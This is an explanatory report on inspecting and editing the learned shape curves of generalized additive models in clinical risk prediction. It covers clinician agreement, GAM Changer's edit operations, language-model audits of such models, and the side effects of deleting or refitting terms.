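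Removing the other 13 curves did not visibly improve performance and may have made it slightly worse. All these figures varied by about 0.01 to 0.03 across five versions of the training data, so the small differences are not meaningful. The lack of improvement does not count against the removals, because a model tends to score better on held-out records when it keeps a pattern that comes from past care. The PTT curves may be an exception. Removing them should have helped, because the held-out records came from the end of the study period, probably after the hospital had changed the test. Any such benefit is too small to see in the totals.

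Hegselmann and colleagues also tested the approach on a Boston database. They retrained the model on the Boston records and obtained an AUC of 0.760. The result supports their choice of features, but it does not test the curves that the Münster team had approved.

### What made the curves hard to judge

During the inspection, the team noticed that it tended to construct explanations for curves without clear evidence. This is a serious weakness in a method that depends on medical judgement, because a doctor can nearly always think of a reason for a curve's shape. If risk falls at high values, the doctor might suppose that those patients received more treatment, and if it rises, that they were sicker. A team could guard against this by writing down the shape it expects before it opens the graph, though the Münster study did not try that.

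The team also trusted the model more when a curve was obscure, so it could give too little scrutiny to the terms that most needed it. When team members couldn't say what a term meant, they couldn't easily say what was wrong with it, and they tended to assume that the algorithm had found something useful.

Many of the features were unfamiliar to the doctors, who usually consider several measurements together over the whole course of an illness. Here they had to judge one number at the moment of discharge. Trends and measures of spread were harder to judge than ordinary values. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest letting clinicians choose, before training begins, features they understand.

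The team never had a clear line between terms to keep and terms to remove. Most terms showed some sign of at least one problem, and the team felt it could have decided either way on many of them. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that a second team would have chosen differently. They think a more precise description of how the hospital would use the model might lead to firmer rules.

Inspectors also cannot judge a term that is no longer in the model. The team found no unfair differences in care, but this zero in the table is weak evidence that the model was fair. The automatic selection had dropped the patient's sex, the place the patient was admitted from and the use of drugs that raise blood pressure. A model without a term for sex can still treat men and women differently through proxies, and inspectors would not see this in any single curve. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that the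 selection may have removed features that would have exposed a problem.

The study cannot tell how many faults the team overlooked, because nobody knew in advance how many there were.

### Can doctors read the curves correctly?

An earlier experiment at the same hospital tested doctors' ability to read a curve separately from their ability to judge it. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020), twelve doctors watched a ten-minute introduction and then answered questions about eight terms from a model of hospital deaths, four of them single curves and four heat maps. The researchers had chosen half of the terms because they agreed with medical knowledge and half because they contradicted it.

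The doctors read values off the graphs correctly 91% of the time. They also judged whether statements about the graphs were true, such as that risk was lowest at around 20 breaths per minute, and got 83% right, where guessing would give about 50%. Specialists did best on these statements, at 89%, and doctors still in training scored 78%. The typical doctor felt "certain" of having understood a graph, so some were confident about graphs they had partly misread.

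The twelve doctors agreed on which of the eight terms to keep about as often as they would have by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.01. It would have been 1 if every doctor had rejected the four terms that contradicted medical knowledge and kept the other four. Hegselmann and colleagues explain that some doctors accepted most terms and planned to treat the model's predictions with caution, while others accepted only terms that matched their own knowledge. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but its 95% interval, from −0.07 to 0.10, includes only values close to chance.

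The researchers left out the histograms and error bars for simplicity, which made the test harder than a real inspection, but they also made it easier by choosing eight terms with fairly clear meanings from the model's 68. The doctors complained most about faint colours in heat maps and about curves that rose and fell over small changes in a value. Straight lines were the easiest to read.

More recent studies have not always asked clinicians to look for faults. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians at one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven questions, with average scores between 3.60 and 4.60. They rated the explanations highly for matching clinical experience. Such a rating measures whether clinicians like an explanation, and the model can still contain an inappropriate pattern elsewhere even if the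 explanation matches their experience.

*Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (2026) includes a more thorough check. The researchers removed respiratory support, the feature that dominated their model, and looked at which features became most important in its place. Most were measurements of oxygen, blood acidity and tissue damage, which made medical sense. They also plotted how predicted risk changed with individual features and found the plots consistent with what doctors would expect. These results are reassuring about the features they examined, but they show that the model looks plausible, not that inspection would detect a known fault.

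### Equally accurate models can show different curves

However skilled, a clinician can judge only the curves on the screen, and another training method might have produced different ones. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of additive model on ten datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the AUCs of the four best kinds differed by at most 0.002. On the pneumonia data, an EBM reached an AUC of 0.853, and a model made of smooth curves called splines reached 0.852.

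Their most striking example uses criminal records from Florida to predict whether a defendant would offend again. A spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the EBM that works on the most informative feature at each step showed almost none. The two models performed almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.743 and 0.745. An expert who saw only the second model would miss the race effect that they would probably object to in the first.

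This can happen because features overlap. If two features x1 and x2 rise and fall together, then for almost any function h

f1(x1) + f2(x2) ≈ [f1(x1) + h(x1)] + [f2(x2) − h(x2)]

Both curves change, while the predictions stay almost the same. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) likewise notes that when the parts of an additive model are correlated, there is no single correct way to divide the effect between them. The variant EBM puts most of a shared effect on the strongest feature, so the model can appear not to use race even though related features carry its effect. The ordinary EBM spreads the effect across the related features.

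The Münster model had many overlapping features. It contained four curves for body temperature, for example, and the team removed two of them. Hegselmann and colleagues had already had the same problem in the 2020 experiment with the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of how conscious a patient is. The total score and each of its parts had a separate curve, so nobody could interpret one without the others.

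The training method also affects which faults are visible. In an intensive care dataset, someone had filled in missing values of a blood oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors often skip the test in healthier patients, so the EBM showed a sudden drop in risk at exactly 332, which a careful inspector would question. The spline model could not fit such a sharp drop, so it bent the whole curve between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients whose measured values were in that range.

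The EBM's curve for blood pressure had dips near 175, 200 and 225 mmHg. Chang and colleagues attribute them to doctors starting more aggressive treatment at those values. But when they generated artificial outcomes whose true risk changed smoothly with blood pressure, the tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Some of what looks like a treatment effect may therefore come from the training method. Chang and colleagues still recommend tree-based models because these models reveal more faults, but an inspector using one can expect some false alarms.

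### Language models as inspectors

Reading every curve takes hours and doctors disagree, so researchers have tried having a language model read the curves first. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues converted each curve of a pneumonia model into a text list of intervals, each with its contribution and error range. GPT-4 summarised the curves one at a time, then used its summaries to list surprises.

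Several of the patterns GPT-4 called surprising were worth flagging. It identified the drop in risk at very high creatinine and sodium, which researchers have since examined with statistical tests, and suggested more aggressive care as one possible reason for the creatinine curve. It also flagged negative values for albumin, a blood protein, which are impossible. But it left asthma off its list of the most surprising features, and it called the fall in risk with rising blood pressure surprising, although dangerously low blood pressure is a well-known sign of severe infection.

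GPT-4 also gave a wrong answer that Lengerich and colleagues call correct. Asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, it converted the age term's contribution of 0.29 to a probability and answered 57.2%. But 0.29 is only one part of the score, which also includes a baseline. With a baseline of −2.2, as in the earlier worked example, an 82-year-old who was average in every other way would have a score of −1.91 and a risk of about 13%.

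An older language model, GPT-3.5, described five surprising patterns in a pneumonia model it had never been shown. Given the same request, GPT-4 replied that it could not see any graphs. Lengerich and colleagues also found that a language model's description of a curve could change when they moved the whole curve up or down, even though this does not affect predictions once the baseline is adjusted. The descriptions depended too much on whether values were above or below zero and too little on the curve's shape. The researchers had seen human experts make the same mistake when they were new to these graphs.

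That paper gives examples but does not count errors. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, counted them by planting flaws in known places. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, including two EBMs, and made three flawed copies of each. A flaw could be a predicted risk that was too low for one group of patients, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step in risk. GPT-6 Astra, a recent model from OpenAI, audited all 32 models three times. It was not shown any curves, so it had to make up patients, submit them to the model and study the predictions.

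It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it as the first problem in 68 of those 69. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect.

The rest of the list was much less reliable. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed their preset test. Most of the failed reports described steps that were real but very small. About 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The EBMs drew the most reports, an average of 22.5 per audit, because their curves consist of steps by design. Of the 24 audits of models with no planted flaw, 21 produced at least one report of a problem. A clinician who received such a list would still have to sort it, though a program could first check each report against the model.

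The flaws in this test were large, and the instructions listed the three kinds to look for. A short program written to detect those kinds found all 24 flaws. No clinicians audited the same models, so the results do not show whether a language model would do better or worse than a team like the one in Münster.

Liu and Yang also asked for relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect, and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Of 601 such relationships from the models without planted flaws, 68 (11%) held up, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. Some of the others may have been real but too weak to detect. Still, an inspector who finds a medical explanation for every unexpected relationship will often be explaining noise.

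## How is a learned relationship changed?

An EBM stores each shape function as a table, with one score for each range, or bin, of the feature's values. To change a learned relationship, an editor overwrites some of those scores, and the next prediction uses the new ones. Choosing the new scores is the difficult part, because the editor has already decided not to trust the records on this point and must rely on an assumption about the disease, the data or how the hospital will use the model.

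*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit an additive model by selecting part of a graph and clicking a button. The team, which included two physicians and several developers of the EBM software, used it to edit a hospital model for sepsis in children and another for pneumonia.

### Five operations on a curve

The bluntest edit sets scores to zero. A score of zero means an average contribution, so the edit assumes that the average is a better guess than what the model learned. It is the smallest sufficient change when a whole effect is inappropriate and nobody knows its correct size, as with asthma. If only part of a curve is wrong, zeroing the whole curve also removes the parts that are right. For example, deleting the age curve in the pneumonia model to remove the drop in risk above 100 would also delete the real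 rise in risk between 50 and 86.

The editor has to zero every part of the term. In the earlier invented example, an editor who zeroed only the bar for asthmatic patients would leave everyone else at about +0.03, so asthma would still lower the predicted risk slightly.

Shifting moves the selected scores up or down by the same amount, which keeps the shape of the curve inside the selected range. The editor must know how far to move the scores. Adding 0.2 multiplies a patient's predicted odds by about 1.22. A shift suits a bin that is separate from the rest of the curve, such as the code for "not measured", or one answer to a yes-or-no feature. In the middle of a continuous curve, it creates a new step at each end of the range. Shifting a whole curve does not change how the model ranks patients, because it has the same effect as changing the baseline.

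The InterpretML library has a related command that multiplies a term by a constant. A factor of 0.5 halves the effect, and a factor of −1 would turn the asthma term into +0.3 for patients with asthma and −0.03 for the rest. The effect would then have the right direction, but nothing in the records supports its size. According to InterpretML, the command also rescales the term's standard deviations, so halving a term halves its error bars even when there is no new evidence about the effect.

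Interpolating draws a straight line between the scores at the two ends of a range. It assumes that both end scores are right and that risk changes evenly between them. It works well for a sudden jump or an isolated bump with plenty of patients on either side. It erases everything the model learned inside the range, so the range should be short. GAM Changer can also fit a regression line through the selected scores, which depends less on the two end points.

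Levelling gives every bin in a range the same score, taken from the leftmost bin, the rightmost bin or the average over the range's patients. An editor who levels a range assumes that risk has stopped changing there, or that nobody knows how it changes. Levelling is the natural choice at the end of a curve, where there are few patients and only one side has a trustworthy score, because interpolation needs a trustworthy score on both sides.

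An editor can also force a curve to rise or fall across a range. This assumes only the direction of the relationship and doesn't change any part that already runs in that direction. It is the smallest sufficient change when a clinician knows that risk should increase with a measurement but not how fast. A U-shaped curve needs two such edits, one for each side.

### Isotonic regression by hand

Both GAM Changer and the InterpretML library force a curve to rise with a method called isotonic regression. If f_b is the learned score of bin b and w_b is the number of patients in it, the method finds the new scores g_b that minimise

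Σ w_b (g_b − f_b)², subject to g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ g₃ ≤ …

Suppose a curve has four bins with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and the bins hold 100, 50, 150 and 80 patients. Going from left to right, 0.2 to 0.5 is a rise and needs no change. The next step, from 0.5 to 0.3, is a fall. The method pools those two bins and gives both their weighted average:

(50 × 0.5 + 150 × 0.3) / (50 + 150) = 70 / 200 = 0.35

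The scores are now 0.2, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.6. They never fall, so the procedure stops. If the first score had been 0.4, the pooled value of 0.35 would have been lower than the first score, and the procedure would have pooled the first three bins at (40 + 70) / 300 ≈ 0.37. The procedure is usually called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm because of this repeated pooling.

Each bin is weighted by its number of patients. With equal weights, the pooled score would have been 0.4. The bin with 150 patients pulls it closer to 0.3, and a bin with three patients would have almost no influence.

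The table applies other edits to the same four bins. The last column is the quantity that isotonic regression minimises.

| Edit | Bin 1 (100 patients) | Bin 2 (50) | Bin 3 (150) | Bin 4 (80) | Weighted squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Force to rise | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Level bins 2 and 3 to the right-hand score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
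| Interpolate from bin 1 to bin 4 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Level bins 2 and 3 to the left-hand score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Set everything to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 58.8 |

Isotonic regression removes the fall with the smallest total squared change in scores. It raises the scores of 150 patients by 0.05 and lowers those of 50 patients by 0.15, so the average score does not change. If missing a sick patient is much worse than a false alarm, a clinician may prefer to level bins 2 and 3 to the left-hand score. This change is four times as large on the same measure, but it lowers nobody's score.

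The edit also changes only the feature's own curve. If the edited age curve rises by 0.1 between two bins but an interaction term for age and cancer falls by 0.3 for patients with cancer, their predicted risk still falls between those bins. InterpretML therefore advises leaving a feature out of every interaction term if its whole effect has to rise.

### Why not require a rising curve during training?

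Many programs for training boosted trees let a developer require a rising curve before training. In *Monotone models*, a feature request to the InterpretML developers, Garve asked for the same option and called correcting the curve afterwards "kind of hacky". Other users agreed, and one expected a model trained under the requirement to be more accurate. That user added that when a curve drops sharply, a smoothing method cannot determine which way to correct it.

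Caruana replied in the same discussion with the example of a dataset that contains two copies of one feature. If a developer requires a rising curve for only one copy, training can use the other copy to undo the rise. The first curve looks correct, but the model as a whole does not behave as that curve suggests. Correlated features allow the same thing to a lesser degree. Caruana accepted that requirements during training are the better method when every feature must have a fixed direction, as one user in a regulated industry needed.

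The library has supported both methods since March 2024. Its developers still recommend editing after training in most cases, but make an exception for physical systems where the direction of the relationship is certain.

### GAM Changer's canvas and panels

GAM Changer runs in a web browser or in a computational notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. The user loads a trained model and a sample of patient records. The main view, the canvas, opens on the feature with the highest average importance and draws its curve as a series of steps. Categorical features appear as bars and most interaction terms as heat maps. When the user selects part of a graph, a toolbar offers the operations described above. After each edit, the user accepts or discards the change.

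A second panel measures the model's performance on the loaded records as the user works. For a yes-or-no outcome, it shows the AUC, the accuracy, and the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. It compares the original model, the model after the last accepted edit, and the current model. The user can calculate these figures for all patients, for patients whose values lie in the selected part of the curve, or for patients in one category, such as women.

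The narrower figures matter because most edits affect few people. If an edit changes the predictions for 28 of 5,000 patients and makes them all wrong, overall accuracy falls by only 0.0056. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy as a secondary measure, useful mainly for catching an edit that accidentally damages the model.

In both hospital examples, the team loaded 5,000 randomly chosen patients from the training data. These records can show which patients an edit affects, but they make the model look more accurate than it is because it was trained on them. The project's instructions, as reproduced on the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, use test records instead.

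A third panel shows how the patients affected by an edit differ from everyone else. For each feature j, GAM Changer compares the share of all training patients in each bin, p_jb, with the share of the selected patients in that bin, q_jb:

d_j = √ Σ_b (p_jb − q_jb)²

The tool then lists the features, starting with those that differ most between the selected patients and all patients. If women make up 50% of all patients and 75% of those selected, the distance for sex is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. A user who is about to change the scores of very old patients can see that most of them are women. If the selection is small, though, some of the differences will be due to chance.

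The last panel keeps a history modelled on Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code. Every accepted edit gets a time, an identifier and an automatic description, to which the user can add a reason. Users can undo an edit or return to any earlier version. Before saving the model, they must review and confirm each edit. The saved file contains the history and the new scores.

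### Editing a sepsis model for children

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician on the team had trained an EBM on records of 26,564 children from a large hospital, and it reached an AUC of 0.865 on the test patients. Seven of its features were continuous: age, temperature, oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The other 83 recorded whether a particular word, such as "fever" or "fall", appeared in the note on why the child came in. The physician made all the edits while three other researchers watched and discussed them on a video call.

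The outcome in the data is whether the child received treatment for sepsis, although Wang and colleagues at one point describe the model's scores as the risk of dying from it. A child whose sepsis the doctors missed therefore counts as a child without the outcome, and the model has partly learned the doctors' habits. The physician judged the curves mainly by whether they made sense as a description of the disease. The edits thus moved the model away from predicting what doctors did and towards estimating which children are ill, which the data do not measure directly.

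Temperature came up first because it was the most important feature. Its curve was U-shaped, which the physician expected, since both fever and an abnormally low temperature can be signs of severe sepsis. Three details looked wrong:

- Predicted risk had a peak at about 96°F (35.6°C). The physician knew of no reason why a child at 96°F should be in more danger than a colder child at 95°F, and replaced the peak with a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F.
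- Risk was flat from 100 to 104°F except for a small dip in the last degree. The flat part was plausible, because many of these children receive drugs that lower fever. The dip might have arisen because doctors waited to see whether the drugs worked, so that treatment for sepsis started too late for the model to count it. The physician levelled the dip, worried that it would make these children look healthier than they were.
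- Between 104 and 105.5°F the curve had many small dips. The physician forced it to rise.

To explain the last edit, the physician imagined a child who died because the child's temperature fell into one of the dips and the model raised no alarm. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said.

Forcing the curve to rise removes the dips, but isotonic regression does this partly by lowering the scores just before each dip. Some children with temperatures in this range must therefore have received slightly lower scores after the edit. Raising each dip to the score on its left would have avoided this. The straight line near 96°F also lowers scores by removing a peak. Because the outcome is treatment, that peak might have come from a cut-off doctors use for low temperature, a possibility Wang and colleagues do not discuss.

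The breathing rate feature was the number of breaths per minute above or below normal for the child's age. Predicted risk was lowest at about −5, not zero. The physician accepted this, reasoning that the official normal range for adults runs up to 20 breaths a minute, while healthy adults take only 12 to 15. Risk also fell again below −21. The physician couldn't think of a physiological explanation for this, so they levelled the scores there.

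On the right side of the curve, predicted risk fluctuated as the breathing rate went from 7 to 40 breaths above normal. The curve was roughly flat between 8 and 28, where many children have bronchiolitis or asthma and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. The team considered a straight line but rejected it because it would have erased this plateau and given many of these children scores that the records did not support. They instead required the curve never to fall, which removed the fluctuations and kept the plateau.

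For systolic blood pressure, also measured against the normal value for age, risk peaked at 15 mmHg below normal and fell at lower readings. Only 19 of the 5,000 loaded patients had a reading more than 20 mmHg below normal, and Wang and colleagues think most such readings were errors. The physician nevertheless raised the score for every reading more than 15 mmHg below normal to 0.38, the score at 15 below. A child with one of these readings now has odds of treatment about 1.46 times those of a child with an average contribution from blood pressure. If the reading is wrong, it may cause a false alarm. The physician preferred that to missing a child with sepsis, and for the same reason did not raise the scores further as blood pressure fell.

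At the other end of the curve, the physician replaced fluctuations between 60 and 80 mmHg above normal with a straight line. A sudden increase in risk above 95 stayed in the model. Those readings were probably errors too, but the increase could only cause extra alarms.

This preference depends on the disease. Wang and colleagues say that in screening for prostate cancer, where a false alarm can do more harm than in sepsis, they might lower a suspicious score instead of raising it. But even for sepsis, staff who receive too many false alarms may stop responding. Wang and colleagues don't report how many more alarms the edited model would raise, or its AUC after the edits.

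They wrote in 2022 that a large hospital would use an adapted version of the model, and they planned to monitor its performance there. It is unclear whether the hospital ever used it.

### Editing the pneumonia model

For the second example, the team returned to data from the 14,199 pneumonia patients whom Caruana and colleagues had studied in 2015. An EBM reached an AUC of 0.853 on the test patients. This time a machine-learning researcher operated GAM Changer, and a physician and two other researchers discussed each edit on the call.

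Above age 100, predicted risk fell to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The group had no strong evidence that people of that age are at lower risk, and the physician worried about denying them care they needed. The group therefore flattened the end of the curve at the score of slightly younger patients.

Of the 5,000 loaded patients, 28 were in the edited range. The edit changed the classification of two of them, both survivors whom the model now wrongly predicted would die. This lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000. The edit also raised the other 26 patients' scores, but not enough to change their classification, so those increases did not affect accuracy. GAM Changer also showed that women were overrepresented among the 28, as expected at that age.

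Two errors among 28 patients are weak evidence about whether the edit was right. The levelled score could be too high for people over 100, or the two survivors could have been lucky or survived because of the care they received. Wang and colleagues accept that finding the true effect of age would take further experiments and causal analysis.

The second edit concerned the jump in risk between ages 86 and 87. The group drew a straight line from 81 to 87, which raised the scores of patients just below the jump, because it worried that patients aged 81 to 86 might otherwise miss care they needed. The line is accurate only if the score at 87 is right and the lower scores before it are too low. If hospitals had treated patients over 85 less actively, that poorer care could instead have inflated the score at 87. Raising the scores is still the more cautious choice for deciding whom to admit.

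Wang and colleagues report that the jump increased the predicted probability of death by 4.89%. If they mean percentage points, the figure seems too large for a typical patient. Raising a risk of 11% to almost 16% would take a jump of about 0.42 in the score, nearly half the range of the age curve (−0.4 to 0.5). At a risk near 50%, a jump of 0.2 would be enough. They may have converted the age score to a probability without the baseline.

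For asthma, the group removed the effect, so a history of asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. They left the size of any such increase to further experiments.

These examples show that a physician can make specific, reasoned changes to a model within a conversation. However, the people who built the tool ran these demonstrations, and a single physician supplied the medical judgement for each model. Another physician might well have made different edits, since the doctors in the Münster experiment agreed about which curves to keep no more often than expected by chance.

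### The software today

GAM Changer is still free to download, but its developers appear to have stopped working on it. As of April 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the last code change as October 2023. The site's late-2024 list, *interpretml/gam-changer issues and pull requests*, includes four unresolved problems. One user reported that the performance panel was empty. Another could not load a model that contained ordered categories, and a third could not load one whose curves the InterpretML library had already forced to rise or fall.

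Changes in the library probably caused several of these faults. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret* shows that a new version in November 2022 introduced the ordered categories and renamed many of the internal tables that GAM Changer reads. A hospital that wants to use GAM Changer now might need old versions of both programs, or a programmer to repair the tool.

The library is still under development. In May 2023 it gained a command to force a curve to rise or fall, and in August 2023 it gained commands to copy a model, rescale a term, and remove terms or features. All of these commands remain in the current documentation. *Package {interpret}* (Jenkins, 2026), the manual for the library's R version, still lists the ability to edit EBMs among their advantages.

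The command to remove a term deletes only the curve or heat map that the user names, while the command to remove a feature deletes its curve and every interaction term that includes it. Removing only the asthma curve would leave any interaction between asthma and another feature in place.

The documentation lists no command for interpolating or levelling part of a curve. To make either edit, a user must write code that puts new scores into the model's table, as the developers did in the first version of their function for forcing a curve to rise. The library also lacks GAM Changer's edit history and display of affected patients. A clinician who cannot program therefore depends on a colleague to make the change and report its effects.

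The commands apply whatever edit the user requests. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification*, a worked example for new users, trains an EBM to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One line of code then forces the age curve to rise from the youngest people to the oldest, although earnings usually fall after retirement. The example measures the model's performance only after this edit, so a reader cannot tell how the edit affected it.

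## What else changes when one relationship is edited?

Deleting or redrawing one term of an additive model leaves the other terms unchanged but can still have large side effects. The edit can change the predicted risk of patients the editor wasn't considering, and the effect the editor wanted to remove can remain in another term. If the model is instead refitted without the feature, part of the feature's effect shifts to its proxies.

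### Does removing a centred term bias the predictions?

Caruana and colleagues claim that an editor can remove a centred term without biasing the predictions. They also state that a model with all its terms removed would predict the death rate observed in the training data for every patient.

The claim about bias holds exactly only for the average score. If sᵢ is patient i's score and fj is the removed term, then

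(1/n) Σ [sᵢ − fj(xij)] = (1/n) Σ sᵢ − 0

The average risk can change, because raising a score from −4 to −3 increases the risk by about three percentage points, while raising it from −1 to 0 increases the risk by 23.

For a weak term, the difference is tiny. In the earlier asthma example, one patient in ten has asthma. If all patients are average in every other way and the baseline is −2.2, the model predicts a risk of 7.6% for patients with asthma and 10.3% for the rest, which averages 10.01%. Without the asthma term, it predicts 9.98% for everybody. The edit therefore lowers predicted deaths by about three per 10,000 patients.

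The change is much larger for a strong term that rises and falls with the rest of the score. Suppose the baseline is −2 and half the patients are old. Age adds 1 to each older patient's score and subtracts 1 from each younger patient's. The other terms combined do the same, because older patients are also sicker.

| Terms in the model | Risk for younger half | Risk for older half | Average score | Average risk |
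|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8% | 50.0% | −2 | 25.9% |
| All except age | 4.7% | 26.9% | −2 | 15.8% |
| None | 11.9% | 11.9% | −2 | 11.9% |

The average score stays the same, but the average risk falls by more than half. If 25.9% of these patients really died, a model with its terms removed would predict less than half the observed rate, contrary to the claim by Caruana and colleagues. Hsiao and colleagues describe the baseline more accurately in their earthquake study. After centring, the baseline equals the model's average log-odds score, which generally differs from the log-odds of the average risk.

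A developer can repair the average by raising the baseline until the predicted and observed rates agree.

Calibration within groups can change even when the average predicted risk barely does. In the asthma example, the edit raises the predicted risk of patients with asthma from 7.6% to 10.0%. If they died at a rate of 7.6% in the records, the edited model overestimates their recorded risk by about a third. The editor wants this mismatch because the recorded rate depended on intensive care. But the edit also needlessly lowers the predicted risk of patients without asthma from 10.3% to 10.0%, because setting the whole term to zero deletes their balancing contribution of about +0.03. An editor can avoid this by giving patients with asthma the same +0.03, so that everyone has a predicted risk of 10.3%.

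Centring also depends on which patients were in the training data. At a hospital where 30% of patients have asthma, the term's average contribution is about −0.07. Deleting the term there would raise the average score by 0.07 and the typical patient's predicted odds of death by 7%.

### Effects that remain in interaction terms

Suppose the pneumonia model also had an interaction term for asthma and age. The term contributes −0.2 for asthma patients under 65, −0.1 for those over 65, and a small positive amount for everyone else, so its average over all patients is zero. If an editor deletes the asthma curve, no asthma graph remains among the single features, but the interaction term still lowers the predicted risk of every patient with asthma.

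This can happen because centring an interaction term fixes only its average over all patients. Its average among patients with asthma can be anything. Call that average m(x1), where x1 is asthma and x2 is age. A developer can move it into the single-feature curve without changing any prediction:

f1(x1) + f12(x1, x2) = [f1(x1) + m(x1)] + [f12(x1, x2) − m(x1)]

For patients with asthma, m is −0.15 if half of them are under 65. After the move, the asthma curve contains asthma's whole average effect, so deleting the curve removes that effect. The interaction term still contributes −0.05 for younger patients with asthma and +0.05 for older ones. To remove asthma's influence completely, the editor has to delete the interaction term too, which can also remove something worth keeping. In the real pneumonia model, for example, deleting the term for age and cancer would also change what the model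 has learned about age.

A weather forecasting case shows a real effect surviving in this way. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, trained an EBM to find overshooting tops in satellite images. These are domes of cloud that rise above a thunderstorm's flat top and often accompany severe weather. The model scored each pixel using its brightness, its infrared temperature, and the roughness of the cloud around it.

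The brightness curve had a spike at dark values. Mitchell and colleagues found that these values came from small low clouds and other dark areas, never from the high cloud where overshooting tops occur, so they flattened the spike to the curve's lowest score. They didn't edit the interaction between brightness and temperature, which still gave high scores to pixels that were both dark and cold. This was useful because such pixels are often in the shadow of an overshooting top. In one test image, the interaction helped the edited model find tops that were largely in shadow. However, a harmful interaction would also have remained after the edit.

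### Deleting a feature compared with refitting without it

When developers don't want a model to use a feature, they often drop the column from the data and train again. Linear regression shows exactly how this differs from deleting the term in the finished model. Suppose a model with two features has learned

y = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + e

where e is the error. The developer wants to remove x1, which is correlated with x2. A second regression describes how x1 varies with x2:

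x1 = α + δx2 + v

Here δ is the slope of x1 on x2, and v is the part of x1 that x2 cannot predict. Substituting this into the model gives

y = (β0 + β1α) + (β2 + β1δ)x2 + (β1v + e)

Least squares makes both v and e uncorrelated with x2, so refitting the model on x2 alone gives x2 a coefficient of β2 + β1δ. The β1δ term is the part of x1's effect that x2 can reproduce. Deleting the centred x1 term from the finished model leaves the coefficient of x2 at β2.

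To see what this means for patients, let x1 be asthma and x2 be an inhaler prescription. All the numbers that follow are invented, and y is the risk of death in percentage points. A patient with neither has a risk of 11%. Asthma lowers it by 4 points because of the intensive care these patients received, and an inhaler raises it by 1 point because its users have worse lungs. One patient in ten has an inhaler. Of the patients with inhalers, 80% have asthma, compared with 5% of the others, so δ = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. After refitting without asthma, the inhaler coefficient is

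1 + (−4 × 0.75) = −2

| Patient | Original model | Asthma term deleted | Refitted without asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma, no inhaler | 11% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| Asthma, no inhaler | 7% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| Inhaler, no asthma | 12% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| Asthma and inhaler | 8% | 11.5% | 8.8% |

Suppose the hospital sends home patients with a predicted risk below 10%. Like the original model, the refitted model would send home most patients with asthma, because most of them have inhalers. It would also send home patients who use an inhaler for some other lung disease. The original model put these patients' risk at 12%, and they did not receive intensive care for asthma. Refitting has spread the error to a new group and made its source impossible to find by looking for an asthma term. If the asthma term were deleted without refitting, the model would send none of these four groups home.

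The same reasoning applies to curves. If a developer drops x1 from an additive model with two features and refits it by least squares, the new curve for x2 at each value equals the old curve plus the average contribution x1 made among patients with that value. If the model has more features, the new curve for each remaining feature can include part of x1's contribution.

Deleting a term removes an effect completely only if the original model attributed the whole effect to that feature. In an EBM, the inhaler curve may already contain part of the asthma effect, and deleting the asthma term leaves that part unchanged. An editor who deletes a term should therefore also check the curves of its likely proxies.

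For logistic models and EBMs that predict a yes-or-no outcome, β2 + β1δ is only an approximation. One reason is that a logistic coefficient can change even when the dropped feature is uncorrelated with the others. Suppose x2 adds 1 to any patient's log-odds, and an unrelated feature adds 4 for half the patients. Without x2, the two halves have log-odds of −2 and +2, and their average risk is 50%. With x2, the log-odds are −1 and +3, and the average risk is about 61%. A model that cannot distinguish the two halves will therefore give x2 a coefficient of only 0.45. Because δ is zero here, the formula would leave the coefficient at 1. The discrepancy is much smaller when the outcome is rare and the dropped feature has a modest effect.

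### Removing race from the kidney equation

The best-known example of removing a feature from a medical formula is the removal of race from an equation for kidney function. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly takes too long for routine use, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine in the blood. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation used creatinine, age, sex and race, and multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Its developers included race because Black participants in earlier studies had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than others with the same measured GFR.

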